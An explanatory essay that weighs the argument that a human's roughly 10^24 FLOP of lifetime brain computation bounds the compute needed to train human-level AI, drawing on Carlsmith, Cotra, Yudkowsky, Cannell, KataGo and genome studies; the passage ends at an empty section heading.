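# Human learning as evidence of how efficient AI training could become

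## The argument and the figures behind it

By a common but uncertain estimate, a human brain performs the equivalent of roughly 10^24 arithmetic operations as a newborn grows into a competent adult. Some AI researchers reason that since every human brain runs a general learning process this efficient, engineers could in time write one for computers. The computation needed to train a machine as capable as a person could then fall to about 10^24 operations.

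The unit in the estimate is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. FLOP/s means floating-point operations per second. The quantities in this debate differ so widely that researchers count in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten, so 4 OOMs is a factor of 10,000.

Training compute is the total FLOP used in training, the stage at which a model acquires its abilities. Running the finished model takes far less compute. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier that uses about 10^10 FLOP to label a picture and took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as many. A brain learns as it runs, so its training compute is all the compute it uses while growing up.

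Training efficiency is the capability developers get per FLOP of training compute. Better methods raise it, which reduces the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. This reduction is called algorithmic progress. If a new method needs only 10^22 FLOP to do what used to take 10^24, that is 2 OOMs of algorithmic progress. Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by the gain in training efficiency since a reference date, so it accounts for both hardware and methods. For example, a run of 10^25 FLOP with methods ten times as efficient as those of 2020 uses 10^26 FLOP of effective compute in 2020 terms.

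The capability forecasters usually have in mind is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society on the scale of the industrial revolution. In an interview with Filan (2021), *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, quantified this as economic growth ten times as fast, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of about every twenty-five. The definition doesn't specify what the software would look like. Human competence is relevant because Cotra thinks a "virtual human", a program that could do a remote worker's job about as well, as cheaply and as quickly as the worker, would be enough to cause such growth. Something a little less capable might also be enough.

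### Where 10^24 comes from

The derivation takes one line:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds ≈ 10^24 FLOP

*Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* (Byrnes, 2021) explains both factors. The first is roughly Carlsmith's median estimate for the brain, and the second is thirty years, or 9.5 × 10^8 seconds.

The choice of thirty years has little effect on the lifetime total. Byrnes suspects that this is far too long, since the most able fifteen-year-olds program better than most adults, but halving the period lowers the total by only 0.3 OOMs. The brain's FLOP/s is much more uncertain. Carlsmith consulted more than thirty experts for Open Philanthropy and arrived at a plausible range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 is enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does, and put the chance that more than 10^21 is needed at less than 10%. The lifetime total,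 which is this rate multiplied by 10^9 seconds, is just as uncertain.

| Brain FLOP/s | Carlsmith's assessment | Lifetime total |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | low end of the plausible range | 10^22 FLOP |
| 10^15 | more likely than not enough | 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^17 | high end of the plausible range | 10^26 FLOP |
| 10^21 | less than 10% chance that more is required | 10^30 FLOP |

The plausible estimates span four orders of magnitude, enough to change what the comparison with AI means. Google used about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train PaLM, its 2022 large language model, according to the research group Epoch AI's visual explanation of Cotra's draft report on forecasting transformative AI. On the middle estimate, that equals two and a half human upbringings, yet PaLM fell well short of an adult's general competence, so Google's methods were plainly less efficient than the brain's. If an upbringing takes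 10^26 FLOP, PaLM had a fortieth of one, and its failings are weak evidence about the quality of its algorithms. If it takes 10^22, PaLM had 250 upbringings, and the gap in efficiency was enormous.

Some estimates are much higher. Carlsmith mentions an informal poll at a workshop on whole brain emulation (copying a brain in software), where the consensus seemed to fall between 10^18 and 10^25 FLOP/s. At those rates, a lifetime would total 10^27 to 10^34 FLOP. But an emulation reproduces the brain's biology in some detail, while the argument from human learning requires only software that performs as well as the brain. Carlsmith's lower range is therefore more relevant here, although he warns that the experts he consulted were not a representative sample and probably leaned towards low estimates.

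Carlsmith was looking for an amount of computing power that would be enough to match the brain. He compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge you know is made of steel. You can work out that 100,000 bricks would be enough to do the steel's job, but this doesn't tell you the smallest number that would. He also denies that the brain has any single "equivalent" in FLOP/s. The 10^24 is therefore a rough amount of computation that would probably be enough, given the right software, to do what a brain does for thirty years.

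Learning is a weak point in this argument. Carlsmith asked how much computation it takes to perform the tasks a brain performs, and a program with fixed abilities could in principle do that. A program that has to learn as a person does must also compute whatever changes occur in the brain during learning. Carlsmith's range allows for those changes, but his shorter account, Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, calls the amount of computation needed for learning a significant source of uncertainty. If learning takes more than he allowed for, that is one of the things that could push the figure above 10^17. He found the reasons for a lower figure more persuasive. Noise and redundancy among neurons suggest that a model might not have to represent each one, and evolution could never redesign the brain from scratch.

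A computer also needs enough memory to store what it has learned and enough bandwidth to move it to where the arithmetic happens. Carlsmith assumes throughout that both are adequate. A machine that can perform 10^15 FLOP/s but has too little of either might be unable to run software that matches the brain's abilities.

### The premises

Set out step by step, the argument has five premises.

1. The brain's learning can be described as computation. This does not mean that neurons do arithmetic, only that enough arithmetic could reproduce what they achieve. Carlsmith takes it for granted that sufficiently powerful computers could perform any cognitive task a brain can; the assumption is widely shared, though Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose are among those who have disputed it. Granting it still leaves open how much a single working example in biology proves about what engineers can build.

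2. That computation costs about 10^24 FLOP from birth to around age thirty. Apart from the uncertainty in the number, there is a question about what kind of thrift the brain displays. People learn from far fewer examples than AI systems do, but a learner can be sparing with examples and still spend a great deal of computation on each of them. Whether the human case is evidence about computation, or mostly about data, decides how much this premise can carry.

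3. An adult's competence comes mainly from learning within a lifetime. A newborn's brain is the product of hundreds of millions of years of natural selection. If most of what makes an adult capable was already present at birth, as structure or instinct, then the lifetime figure leaves out most of the computation that produced it. How much evolution contributed, and whether AI developers would have to repeat that work, is the most contested point in the argument.

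4. Software on chips could match the brain's learning at a similar cost. Living tissue might have advantages that are expensive to imitate. Byrnes expects the opposite, on the ground that chips can skip the biology. A ring of thirty neurons that produces a steady rhythm is laborious to simulate cell by cell, while a programmer who knows what the ring is for can write a sine function in one line. If he is right, the human figure is too high, and the question becomes how far beyond the brain's efficiency software could go.

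5. Research could find that software. Carlsmith is emphatic that a sufficient computer tells us very little about when anyone will know how to program it. The evidence on this premise is of a different sort: how quickly training has become more efficient so far, whether AI systems can speed up the research, and whether a brain-like method could arrive all at once.

If all five premises hold, the training compute for a human-level system can fall to something like 10^24 FLOP, and they do not rule out a further fall. They also do not require software unlike today's neural networks, because years of ordinary improvements to those networks would satisfy the fifth premise just as well as a new kind of algorithm would. Byrnes explores the stronger claim that human intelligence rests on a learning algorithm fundamentally different from deep learning, one that people could understand but have not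 yet worked out. He presents these as assumptions for the sake of discussion and says that he does not exactly believe them. Refuting them would not refute the five premises, which claim less.

### The biological anchors report

The figure entered AI forecasting through *Forecasting Transformative AI from Biological Anchors*, a long draft that Cotra released in 2020. Earlier forecasters, notably Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, had focused on when a computer as powerful as the brain would become cheap. Cotra thought this left out a large expense, because someone who owns a computer that could run the brain's program still has to find the program, which in machine learning means training. So she estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020, and then when a developer could afford it. The brain was her proof of concept, but "training the brain"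 can mean several things, so she used six hypotheses, or anchors. One is the computation of a single lifetime. Another is all the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons, about 10^41 FLOP. For the other four, she started from the brain's FLOP/s and inferred the training compute from how neural networks scale. Epoch AI gives medians for these four between roughly 10^32 and 10^37 FLOP. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post accompanying the release, Cotra cautioned that the particular numbers were still very much in flux.

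Cotra gave the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5%. She multiplied 10^24 by about 1,000, partly because human artefacts tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts, and then adjusted the estimate to rule out scenarios requiring very little compute, which brought the median to nearly 10^28. As a result, 10^24, 10^27 and 10^28 all appear in the forecasting literature under the same name. Byrnes objects that the multiplication double-counts, since Carlsmith had already translated neurons into the operations of human-made chips. His objection has force against the comparison with artefacts. But Cotra also reasoned that many models of the time already needed orders of magnitude more data than a person encounters in a lifetime, and the objection has less force against this reason because it concerns the methods then in use.

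Cotra also gave this anchor a low weight because, if a human lifetime's worth of computation were enough, rich companies should have built something transformative already. She estimated that 10^24 FLOP cost about $10 million in 2019, and DeepMind had already used about 10^23 on AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft II. Byrnes answers that nobody can run an algorithm that nobody has discovered. Both can be right, because Cotra's anchor concerns how much computation training would have required with the methods of 2020, and AlphaStar is good evidence about that. Cotra separately modeled the methods that do not exist yet, which are the subject of the argument from human learning, by having efficiency double every two to three years up to a limit that varied with the anchor.

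Her median date for transformative AI was about 2050. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) calls the report the landmark forecast of the early 2020s and credits it with foreseeing the AI boom, but says a date in the 2050s is no longer plausible.

### How far and how fast

Two questions run through the whole dispute. One is how far the compute requirement can fall, and the other is how fast it will.

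Headroom is researchers' term for the number of orders of magnitude (OOMs) by which training efficiency could still improve. They estimate it by comparing the compute a human uses to learn with the compute present methods would need to reach human-level competence. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) uses 10^24 FLOP for a human lifetime and 10^29 FLOP for GPT-6, assuming that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-6 would be as large as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The difference is 5 OOMs, if each FLOP in such a model is worth as much as one in a brain. The estimate for present methods could be wrong by as much as the estimate for the brain.

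The 10^24 figure doesn't indicate how quickly training could become that efficient. If the gap is 5 orders of magnitude, closing it takes between sixteen and seventeen halvings of the compute requirement. That would take about 17 years at one halving a year, or between 33 and 50 years at Cotra's pace of one every two to three years. Some uses of the argument don't need a date. Matthew Barnett, who has used it against proposals for a pause in AI development, claims only that training at about 10^24 FLOP should eventually be possible. But anyone who wants to know whether a limit on training compute would hold for five years or fifty also has to estimate the pace.

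## What an existence proof can and cannot show

If a system learns something using an amount of compute C, the minimum compute needed to learn it is at most C and may be far lower. For example, if a runner finishes a marathon in two hours and ten minutes, the best possible time is at most that, but it takes other evidence to say how much faster anyone could go. Human learning likewise puts an upper bound on the minimum compute needed for adult competence without establishing a lower bound.

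Headroom depends on that minimum, so an upper bound on the minimum becomes a lower bound on headroom:

headroom = log₁₀(present cost ÷ minimum cost) ≥ log₁₀(present cost ÷ human cost)

Forethought's figures put the right-hand side at 5, so training could become at least 5 orders of magnitude more efficient. The brain's example is equally consistent with a true headroom of 5, 8 or 12 orders of magnitude.

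In the easier case of Carlsmith's bridge comparison, written for Open Philanthropy, the old bridge is made of brick and a builder can count the bricks. The count proves that this many bricks are enough, even if half of them carry no weight, but it doesn't establish "theoretical limits on the efficiency of bridge-building". The brain is more like the steel bridge, because it performs no floating-point operations to count. We can therefore conclude that 10^24 FLOP is enough only if the conversion from neurons to chips is right.

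### From brain tissue to software

The retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, is the clearest example of how far conversions can differ. Moravec assumed that its job is to detect edges and motion, and estimated that a computer could do this with 10^9 calculations per second. Estimates based on neural networks that predict the retina's actual output are 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, at least ten thousand times as high. Carlsmith thinks that Moravec left out much of what the retina does, and that the networks probably use far more arithmetic than the job needs.

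Scaling Moravec's figure up to the whole brain gives 10^12 to 10^15 calculations per second, and scaling up the networks' figure gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s. At 10^20 FLOP/s, a lifetime would total 10^29 FLOP. This equals Forethought's estimate for present methods, so the brain would no longer prove that training could become more efficient. Carlsmith treats the high retina figures as only weak evidence that his own range is too low, but the bound is still only as reliable as the conversion from brain activity to FLOP.

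Memory is a separate difficulty. Jacob Cannell, an engineer who writes about neuroscience and AI, estimates in *Brain Efficiency* (2022) that a single 2021 graphics processor (GPU) could do the arithmetic for a brain-sized network at the brain's slow pace, but has less than a thousandth of the memory needed to store it. A developer would need about a thousand GPUs to store one such network, and could then run about a thousand copies at once. That works out to about one GPU per copy, as long as there is work for all thousand copies.

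GPUs compare even worse with the brain on energy use. A GPU has to fetch most of a network's connection strengths from separate memory chips, while a synapse, the junction between two neurons, stores its strength where it uses it. Cannell calculates that reading 10^15 bits across three centimetres of wiring takes about 3 kilojoules. Doing this a hundred times a second would draw 300 kilowatts, while the brain uses about 10 watts.

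In a later essay, *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023), Cannell calculates how this changes the lifetime figure. He estimates that the brain performs about 10^14 synaptic operations per second, or 10^23 in a lifetime. Few neurons are active at any moment, but GPUs work best when they multiply whole blocks of numbers, including the zeros. Cannell therefore counts each synaptic operation as about 100 FLOP on a GPU, for a total of 10^25 FLOP. He estimates that training a human-level system on GPUs would take 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP, depending mostly on how much the shortage of memory bandwidth matters. The existence proof still holds, but on real hardware the bound could be one or two orders of magnitude higher than 10^24 FLOP.

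The brain's example shows that the task is possible but leaves open how long it will take, because somebody also has to find the software. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec put the brain at 10^13 operations per second and expected supercomputers to reach that speed by 2010. They reached it in 2008, as Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, recounts in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), but there was still no human-level program. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected in the comments that the essay treats Moravec unfairly. Moravec had expected the same computing power to cost $10 million before 2010 and $1,000 by 2030, and Christiano reads him as placing AI's large effects somewhere in between. On either reading, enough hardware could exist for years before anyone knew how to write the software.

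Unlike a mathematician who knows only that a solution exists, researchers can study a working example, the brain. So far, though, they can observe little of how it works. Carlsmith reports that neuroscientists have no reliable way to measure how a neuron turns its inputs into outputs while an animal behaves normally, and that they often don't know what task a group of cells performs.

### Yudkowsky's objection

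In his essay, Yudkowsky criticizes forecasts that start from biology, including Cotra's. He observes that the human brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody concludes that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. People reject that inference because they know that neurons use energy to pump ions across membranes, while chips use it to switch transistors. Brains and AI systems will also use computation in very different ways, but Yudkowsky argues that comparing their FLOP seems more reasonable only because we don't know the details on either side. If an argument from equal resource use were valid for computation, it would also be valid for energy, and would support the 20-watt forecast that everyone rejects.

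Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022) illustrates the objection with a Victorian scientist trying to predict when people will build spaceships. Because the moon travels through space, the scientist measures its diameter and extrapolates the growth of ocean liners until they are as wide as the moon. The moon proves that objects can travel through space, but its size has almost no bearing on when engineers will build one that does, and the first artificial satellite was 58 centimetres across.

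This is a strong objection to using 10^24 to predict how much compute the first human-level system will need, but a much weaker one to using it as an upper bound. Yudkowsky himself reasons that human-level AI must be possible because brains achieve human-level intelligence, and he is confident that a builder who really understood the problem could match a human mind with fewer FLOP/s than the brain puts to use. He objects to treating the brain's compute as typical of minds in general.

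The comparison with watts is also imperfect, because the brain draws twenty watts and a chip might need far more to do the same work. Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s is already an estimate for a computer, so it tries to account for the difference in mechanisms, though the retina figures show why his conversion may be inaccurate. His estimate can't cover algorithms unlike the brain's. Researchers will be using such algorithms until they understand the brain's, and these could need much more computation.

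Several people answered Yudkowsky in the comments. Carl Shulman, who studies the long-run future of AI, argued that forecasters have good reason to base their models on compute, whatever they think of the brain. The computing power available to AI research has grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of researchers by only a few, so hardware explains more of the progress. Christiano asked what the alternative was, since he thought forecasts resembling the biological anchors had done fairly well compared with the other available methods. These replies support using compute as an input to forecasts, but they don't show that a brain and a program use it in similar ways.

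Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, argued that the compute the brain uses is an upper bound on what people will need to match it. They will need that much if evolution found the best available algorithm, and less if it found a worse one. Kosoy made this conditional on evolution being unable to discover algorithms that human researchers cannot. If researchers cannot discover the brain's method, the brain still proves that learning with so little compute is physically possible, but developers might never benefit.

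There is some evidence that it lies inside. Carlsmith notes that neural networks trained to recognise images are among the best predictors of activity in the visual cortex, although nobody designed them for that, and that they detect features similar to those the cortex detects. So the mechanisms overlap in at least one area. But these networks also make mistakes that no person would make, and vision is only a small part of what an adult can do.

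### Is the brain close to a floor?

Cannell holds that the figure is much more than an upper bound. He thinks evolution pushed the brain close to the greatest intelligence possible for the energy it uses, so anyone who matches it will have little room left to improve. He places the brain near the Pareto frontier, the set of designs in which no quality can improve unless another gets worse. A car maker far from the frontier can make a car both safer and more economical, but at the frontier a safer car is heavier and therefore uses more fuel.

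Cannell's most developed argument is about energy. Yudkowsky had written that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows. Cannell replies that if the brain performs 10^14 synaptic operations per second on 10 watts, each operation takes about 10^-13 joules, or 600,000 electronvolts. A millionfold improvement in efficiency would leave less than one electronvolt per operation. Cannell thinks an ordinary chip needs about one electronvolt to switch a single bit reliably, and a synaptic operation is more like a multiplication, which involves many bits.

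A pseudonymous critic, DaemonicSigil, replied in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023) that the physical limits are looser. The Landauer limit sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit, about 0.02 electronvolts at room temperature. In principle, a machine could recover the rest of the energy that represents the bit, and could multiply two eight-bit numbers using less than 0.32 electronvolts. Moving information requires no energy in principle, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using any.

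Cannell replied that he meant conventional computers, which throw the energy away, and agreed that he should say so more consistently. The narrower claim that remains is that the brain is near the limit for the kind of computer people now know how to build. New engineering could overturn that claim.

Even if Cannell is right about energy, the brain's training compute could be well above the minimum. Energy efficiency is the number of operations a machine performs per joule, so a chip at the physical limit can still run a wasteful learning algorithm. For example, Facebook trained its Go program ELF OpenGo for about 74 GPU-years on V100 GPUs. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, describes KataGo, which became stronger than ELF after about 1.4 GPU-years on the same type of chip. KataGo's learning was therefore about fifty times as efficient on equally efficient hardware.

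Cannell argues separately that the brain's learning is hard to beat. Evolution varied neural circuits for hundreds of millions of years and produced similar general solutions in distantly related animals. AI researchers then explored the same range of designs more quickly and also ended up with neural networks. Cannell concludes that a method many orders of magnitude better is unlikely to exist, though he leaves some room for better software.

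This deserves some weight, because animals need food to power each operation, and evolution therefore favored using fewer. But evolution could only use what living cells can build, and, as Yudkowsky notes, general intelligence is very recent compared with neurons. That animals and engineers both use neural networks is good evidence that such networks work well, but it doesn't show how much compute the best possible network needs. Two families of network can resemble each other while both are far from the optimum, and networks can differ widely in efficiency, as KataGo and ELF do.

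Cannell calls his software argument "softer and less quantitative" than his hardware argument, and relies partly on his record of having predicted the success of large neural networks. One commenter in the same discussion said that Cannell has a complete argument that nobody can greatly outperform the brain on certain physical measures, but nothing comparable for general reasoning. Another, commenting on *Brain Efficiency*, pointed out that humans were merely the first species clever enough for a technological civilisation, and that the first to cross a threshold is likely to be only just above it. The same commenter mentioned the mathematician John von Neumann, whose brain was far more productive than most on roughly the same energy. Cannell answered that "optimal" must be used carefully and always refers to a particular measure.

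Cannell and his critics therefore agree on the upper bound but disagree about what lies below it. If Cannell is right, the 5 OOMs in Forethought's comparison are nearly all the possible improvement, and on his higher estimates for GPUs they may slightly exceed it. If he is wrong, 5 OOMs is the minimum improvement possible.

### A worked example from Go

A person and a program can be compared on one narrow skill, playing Go. According to Wu's paper, KataGo's main training run in 2019 used an average of 26 to 27 V100s for 19 days. Carlsmith puts a V100 at up to 10^14 FLOP/s. The human in this comparison is a hypothetical professional who practises eight hours a day for ten years, about 1.05 × 10^8 seconds, and whose brain runs at the middle estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s.

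| Learner | Time × speed | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Go professional | 1.05 × 10^8 seconds × 10^15 FLOP/s | 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP |
| ELF OpenGo | 74 GPU-years (2.3 × 10^9 seconds) × 10^14 FLOP/s | 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP |
| KataGo | 1.4 GPU-years (4.4 × 10^7 seconds) × 10^14 FLOP/s | 4.4 × 10^21 FLOP |

ELF used about twice as much compute as the professional. KataGo used about a twenty-fourth as much as the professional, although Wu describes its trained networks as superhuman. Chips rarely reach their maximum speed, so the real totals for both programs were probably lower. The human figure is much less certain. If the brain runs at 10^17 FLOP/s, KataGo used less than a two-thousandth of the professional's compute. If it runs at 10^13 FLOP/s, KataGo used four times as much, and the professional learned more efficiently.

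KataGo's advantage over ELF came from changes in method. Both programs learned by playing against themselves, starting from random moves. Among other changes, Wu had KataGo search thoroughly on only about a quarter of its moves and quickly on the rest, so it finished more games and had more wins and losses to learn from. Wu also trained the network to predict who would own each point on the board at the end of the game. A wrong prediction about one corner shows where the mistake was, which is hard to tell from a loss alone. Some of the improvements would apply to other problems, but others, such as the ownership predictions and some of the board information Wu gave the network, are specific to Go.

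On the middle estimate, then, the brain expends more than is needed to learn Go. Cannell explains why this doesn't extend to everything an adult learns. The rules of Go determine what follows from every move, so a very small program can predict the game exactly. A small network is therefore enough to learn it, and most of a brain's capacity is wasted on it. KataGo could also easily generate unlimited practice, and it played 4.2 million games, while Cannell estimates that a professional plays about 4,000 a year, or 40,000 in ten years. Children have no simulator that can easily give them millions of perfectly accurate rehearsals of running a business or raising a family.

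The table's human total is also an imperfect measure of the computation needed to learn Go. It includes what a professional's brain uses for sight, posture and hunger during those eight hours, which makes it too high for Go alone. But it omits the years players had already spent learning about space, planning and language. A lifetime's 10^24 FLOP covers all of those abilities and the capacity to learn a new game, whereas KataGo's training produced a program that can only play Go.

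## What evolution contributed before birth

Evolution had shaped the Go professional's brain before any practice began, so the lifetime figure may leave out most of the computation behind an adult's competence. Cotra's estimate of evolution's total computation, 10^41 FLOP, is 10^17 times the lifetime figure. If AI developers had to repeat even a hundred-millionth of that computation, they would need 10^33 FLOP, far more than Forethought's estimate for present methods.

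Whether AI developers would have to reproduce evolution's work through training depends on what a child inherits. It might be stored knowledge, with skills and facts already present in the brain's connections, as they are in a trained network's weights (the adjustable strengths of its connections). It might be a good learning algorithm, with a suitable network layout and well-chosen settings, such as how quickly each part should learn. Or it might be a set of reward signals, like pain, hunger and curiosity, that direct learning towards what matters. Developers would probably have to train stored knowledge into a machine, whereas an algorithm and its reward signals are more like a program, which somebody has to write once.

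### What fits in a genome

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each can take four values, which is two bits of information, so the whole genome holds at most 6 × 10^9 bits, or 750 megabytes. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, compares this capacity with the brain's wiring. There are about 10^11 neurons with at least 1,000 synapses each, or 10^14 connections. Identifying one neuron among 10^11 takes about 37 bits, so a full list of connections would need:

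10^14 connections × 37 bits ≈ 3.7 × 10^15 bits

Listing every connection in the human brain would take about 460 terabytes, some 600,000 times what the human genome can hold, even without recording how strong each connection is. A roundworm has only 302 neurons, and its genome could list every connection between them many times over.

Today's largest AI models take up terabytes. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) concludes that the genome can't contain anything like a pretrained model's weights. He puts the genome at 3 gigabytes by counting a whole byte for each base pair. Two bits are enough, but his conclusion also holds at that smaller size. Much of the genome also has nothing to do with the brain, since every cell needs instructions for getting energy and copying itself.

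The argument rules out a genome that specifies the brain's connections one by one, but a genome could still encode knowledge that a short rule can express. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) tested how much such rules can achieve. They trained a network of about 636,000 parameters to recognise handwritten digits, together with a much smaller network that served as its genome. The small network takes the labels of any two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them, so it can generate the whole large network. The team alternated between training the large network and refitting the small one to it, 500 times. The resulting genome had fewer than 2,000 parameters, and the network it generated classified 94% of digits correctly before any training of its own, compared with 98% for a fully trained network and 10% for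 guessing.

A small genome can also make later learning much faster. The same team took a network that classified photographs of things like aeroplanes and cats and compressed it into a genome 92 times smaller. A network generated from that genome learned to read house numbers in about one pass through the training data, while one that started from random weights took about twenty. The benefit depended on how closely the tasks were related. A genome made from handwritten digits slightly slowed learning to recognise types of clothing. These networks were tiny, and the compression was far short of 600,000-fold. Still, a bias that easily fits in a genome could reduce the learning needed in a lifetime by a factor of ten or more.

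A small genome could still have taken a lot of computation to produce. The 2,000 parameters came from 500 rounds of training a network more than 300 times as large, and the genome's 750 megabytes could likewise be the product of 10^41 FLOP of trial and error. The genome's size limits how much information a child inherits, but not how much computation evolution used to find that information.

### Inborn skills and a cortex that starts from scratch

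Zador believes that most animal behavior comes from the genome. Spiders are born ready to hunt, and a colt walks within hours of birth. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents. Selection favors such skills because an animal that spends its first month learning to feed and flee is less likely to survive. Learning is worth the delay when the environment changes too quickly for genes to keep up. For example, a fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are.

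If Zador is right, comparing AI training with a human lifetime is unfair to AI. A network that starts from random weights has to acquire both what animals get from evolution and what they learn, and he suggests that its training could just as well be called "supervised evolution" as "supervised learning". But he grants that humans are an outlier, staying immature for longer than perhaps any other animal.

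Byrnes, in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (revised 2026), proposes that more than 90% of the human brain by volume, including the cortex, starts out useless, in the sense that its first outputs help the newborn no more often than chance would. The genome supplies the learning rules, the large-scale layout and the settings, so this part of the brain is not a blank slate, but its content comes from learning. The brainstem and hypothalamus work from birth, and Byrnes credits them with the inborn skills that Zador describes. Mice, for example, have a brainstem circuit that detects approaching birds and connects directly to one that makes them run.

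Byrnes cites researchers who report that the cortex doesn't control a newborn's eye, face or limb movements and takes over gradually during the first year and beyond. He also points to the similarity between regions of the cortex. If the areas for vision, language and planning run nearly the same algorithm, they probably came to do such different things by learning from different inputs. He admits that experiments on newborns are hard to interpret. Scientists have disagreed for decades, for example, about whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out a tongue or just stick out their own at anything interesting. A three-month-old has already had 4 million waking seconds in which to learn.

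Recent maps of the mouse brain fit Byrnes's division fairly well. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, report that the cortex and cerebellum have the most neurons, but the hypothalamus and brainstem have the greatest variety of neuron types. Most regions of the cortex share the same types. Chen and Macosko infer that evolution enlarged the learning regions by adding copies of a standard unit, and encoded detailed instructions mainly for the regions that handle drives and reflexes. This makes detailed inborn wiring in the cortex less likely, because genetic wiring rules depend on chemical differences between neurons. But the maps also show modest local differences within the cortex, and we can't tell from a count of cell types how much wiring those differences specify.

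### A game without its familiar cues

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much people rely on prior knowledge when they learn something new. They built a simple platform game in which the player must fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and enemies. Then they changed the game's appearance to hide one kind of cue at a time, keeping the rules and the shortest route the same. A different group of 120 online workers played each version without instructions.

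| Version of the game | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes |
| Keys, spikes and ladders drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 minutes |
| Background textured to look like platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes |
| As above, with no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 minutes |
| Plain blocks hidden among many decoy blocks | 7.7 minutes |
| All of these cues hidden | about 20 minutes |

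With every cue hidden, people moved around almost at random and died about 40 times on average, compared with about three in the original. So many gave up that the researchers more than doubled the pay.

They also tested a learning program on a smaller game. People finished it in about 3,000 actions with familiar textures and 6,500 with unfamiliar ones, while the program needed about 4 million for either version. People were about 1,300 times as efficient as the program with familiar textures and 600 times as efficient with unfamiliar ones. In the larger game, hiding every cue slowed people elevenfold. If it had done the same here, they would still have been over 100 times as efficient as the program. People still knew about gravity and which arrow key does what, so the remaining gap reflects more than the quality of their learning algorithm. The program was a 2018 system that started with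 no knowledge of the world, unlike models that have since trained on much of the internet.

The experiment doesn't separate what evolution contributed from what players learned after birth. Some of their knowledge, such as that keys open doors, is clearly learned. Dubey and colleagues note that the cues whose removal hurt players most correspond to what infants understand earliest. Babies treat objects as connected wholes by two months and group similar things at three to five months, but recognize individual objects quickly only at 18 to 24 months. Even an ability that appears at two months could be inborn or learned very early. The distinction matters because the lifetime figure of 10^24 FLOP already includes everything a person has learned since birth and omits only the inborn part of a player's advantage.

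### Skills too recent to inherit

In a November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever suggested that evolution gave people a great deal of help with vision, hearing and movement. He believes that at five he could already recognize cars well enough to drive, though he had spent most of his time at home and seen little variety. But people also learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably, and these are too recent for natural selection to have prepared anyone for them. He concludes that people "might have just better machine learning, period".

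This is good evidence that people don't inherit knowledge of mathematics or code. It is weaker evidence against inherited knowledge in general, since a programmer may be reusing older abilities such as language, spatial reasoning and planning. It also doesn't rule out that people inherit a better learning algorithm. Sutskever takes the human example as proof that a machine could learn this way, but warns that neurons may do more computation than people think. People also learn mathematics from teachers and textbooks that condense centuries of other people's thinking, an inheritance that neither the genome nor the lifetime figure includes.

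Patel adds that even if pretraining is how AI catches up with evolution, the catching up should be finished once pretraining ends. An educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language, but a pretrained model still needs a great many expert examples for each new skill. This argument is about data and doesn't address how much computation a person uses on each example.

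### Reward signals as the inheritance

Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind neuroscience researcher who runs the research organisation Convergent Research, suspects that reward signals are the most important thing humans inherit. Language models mostly learn from one simple objective, predicting the next word. In another interview with Patel, *AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, Marblestone suggests that evolution built many objectives for different brain areas and stages of development, and that together they work like a curriculum.

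This would explain how so much could fit in the genome, since a reward rule may need only a line of code. But the genome can't refer to concepts a child hasn't learned yet. Marblestone takes his answer to this problem from Byrnes. Suppose an inborn circuit makes a child flinch when something small and dark darts towards it. Another part of the brain learns to predict the flinch from whatever the child is perceiving or thinking. Eventually the word "spider" is enough to trigger the prediction, although the genome contains nothing about words. Marblestone's Asterisk essay *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* gives the example of songbirds, which practise thousands of times while dopamine neurons signal whether each note came closer to the tutor's song they remember.

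Better training signals can save computation. KataGo, for example, needed less computation to train because it also learned to predict who would own each point on the board. There is also good evidence for specialised drives. Chen and Macosko cite experiments in which stimulating particular cells in rodents produced thirst, itch or nausea. But no one has measured how much of human learning efficiency comes from these signals. Marblestone calls his view a hunch and says he doesn't claim to know the answer.

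### When the bill comes due again

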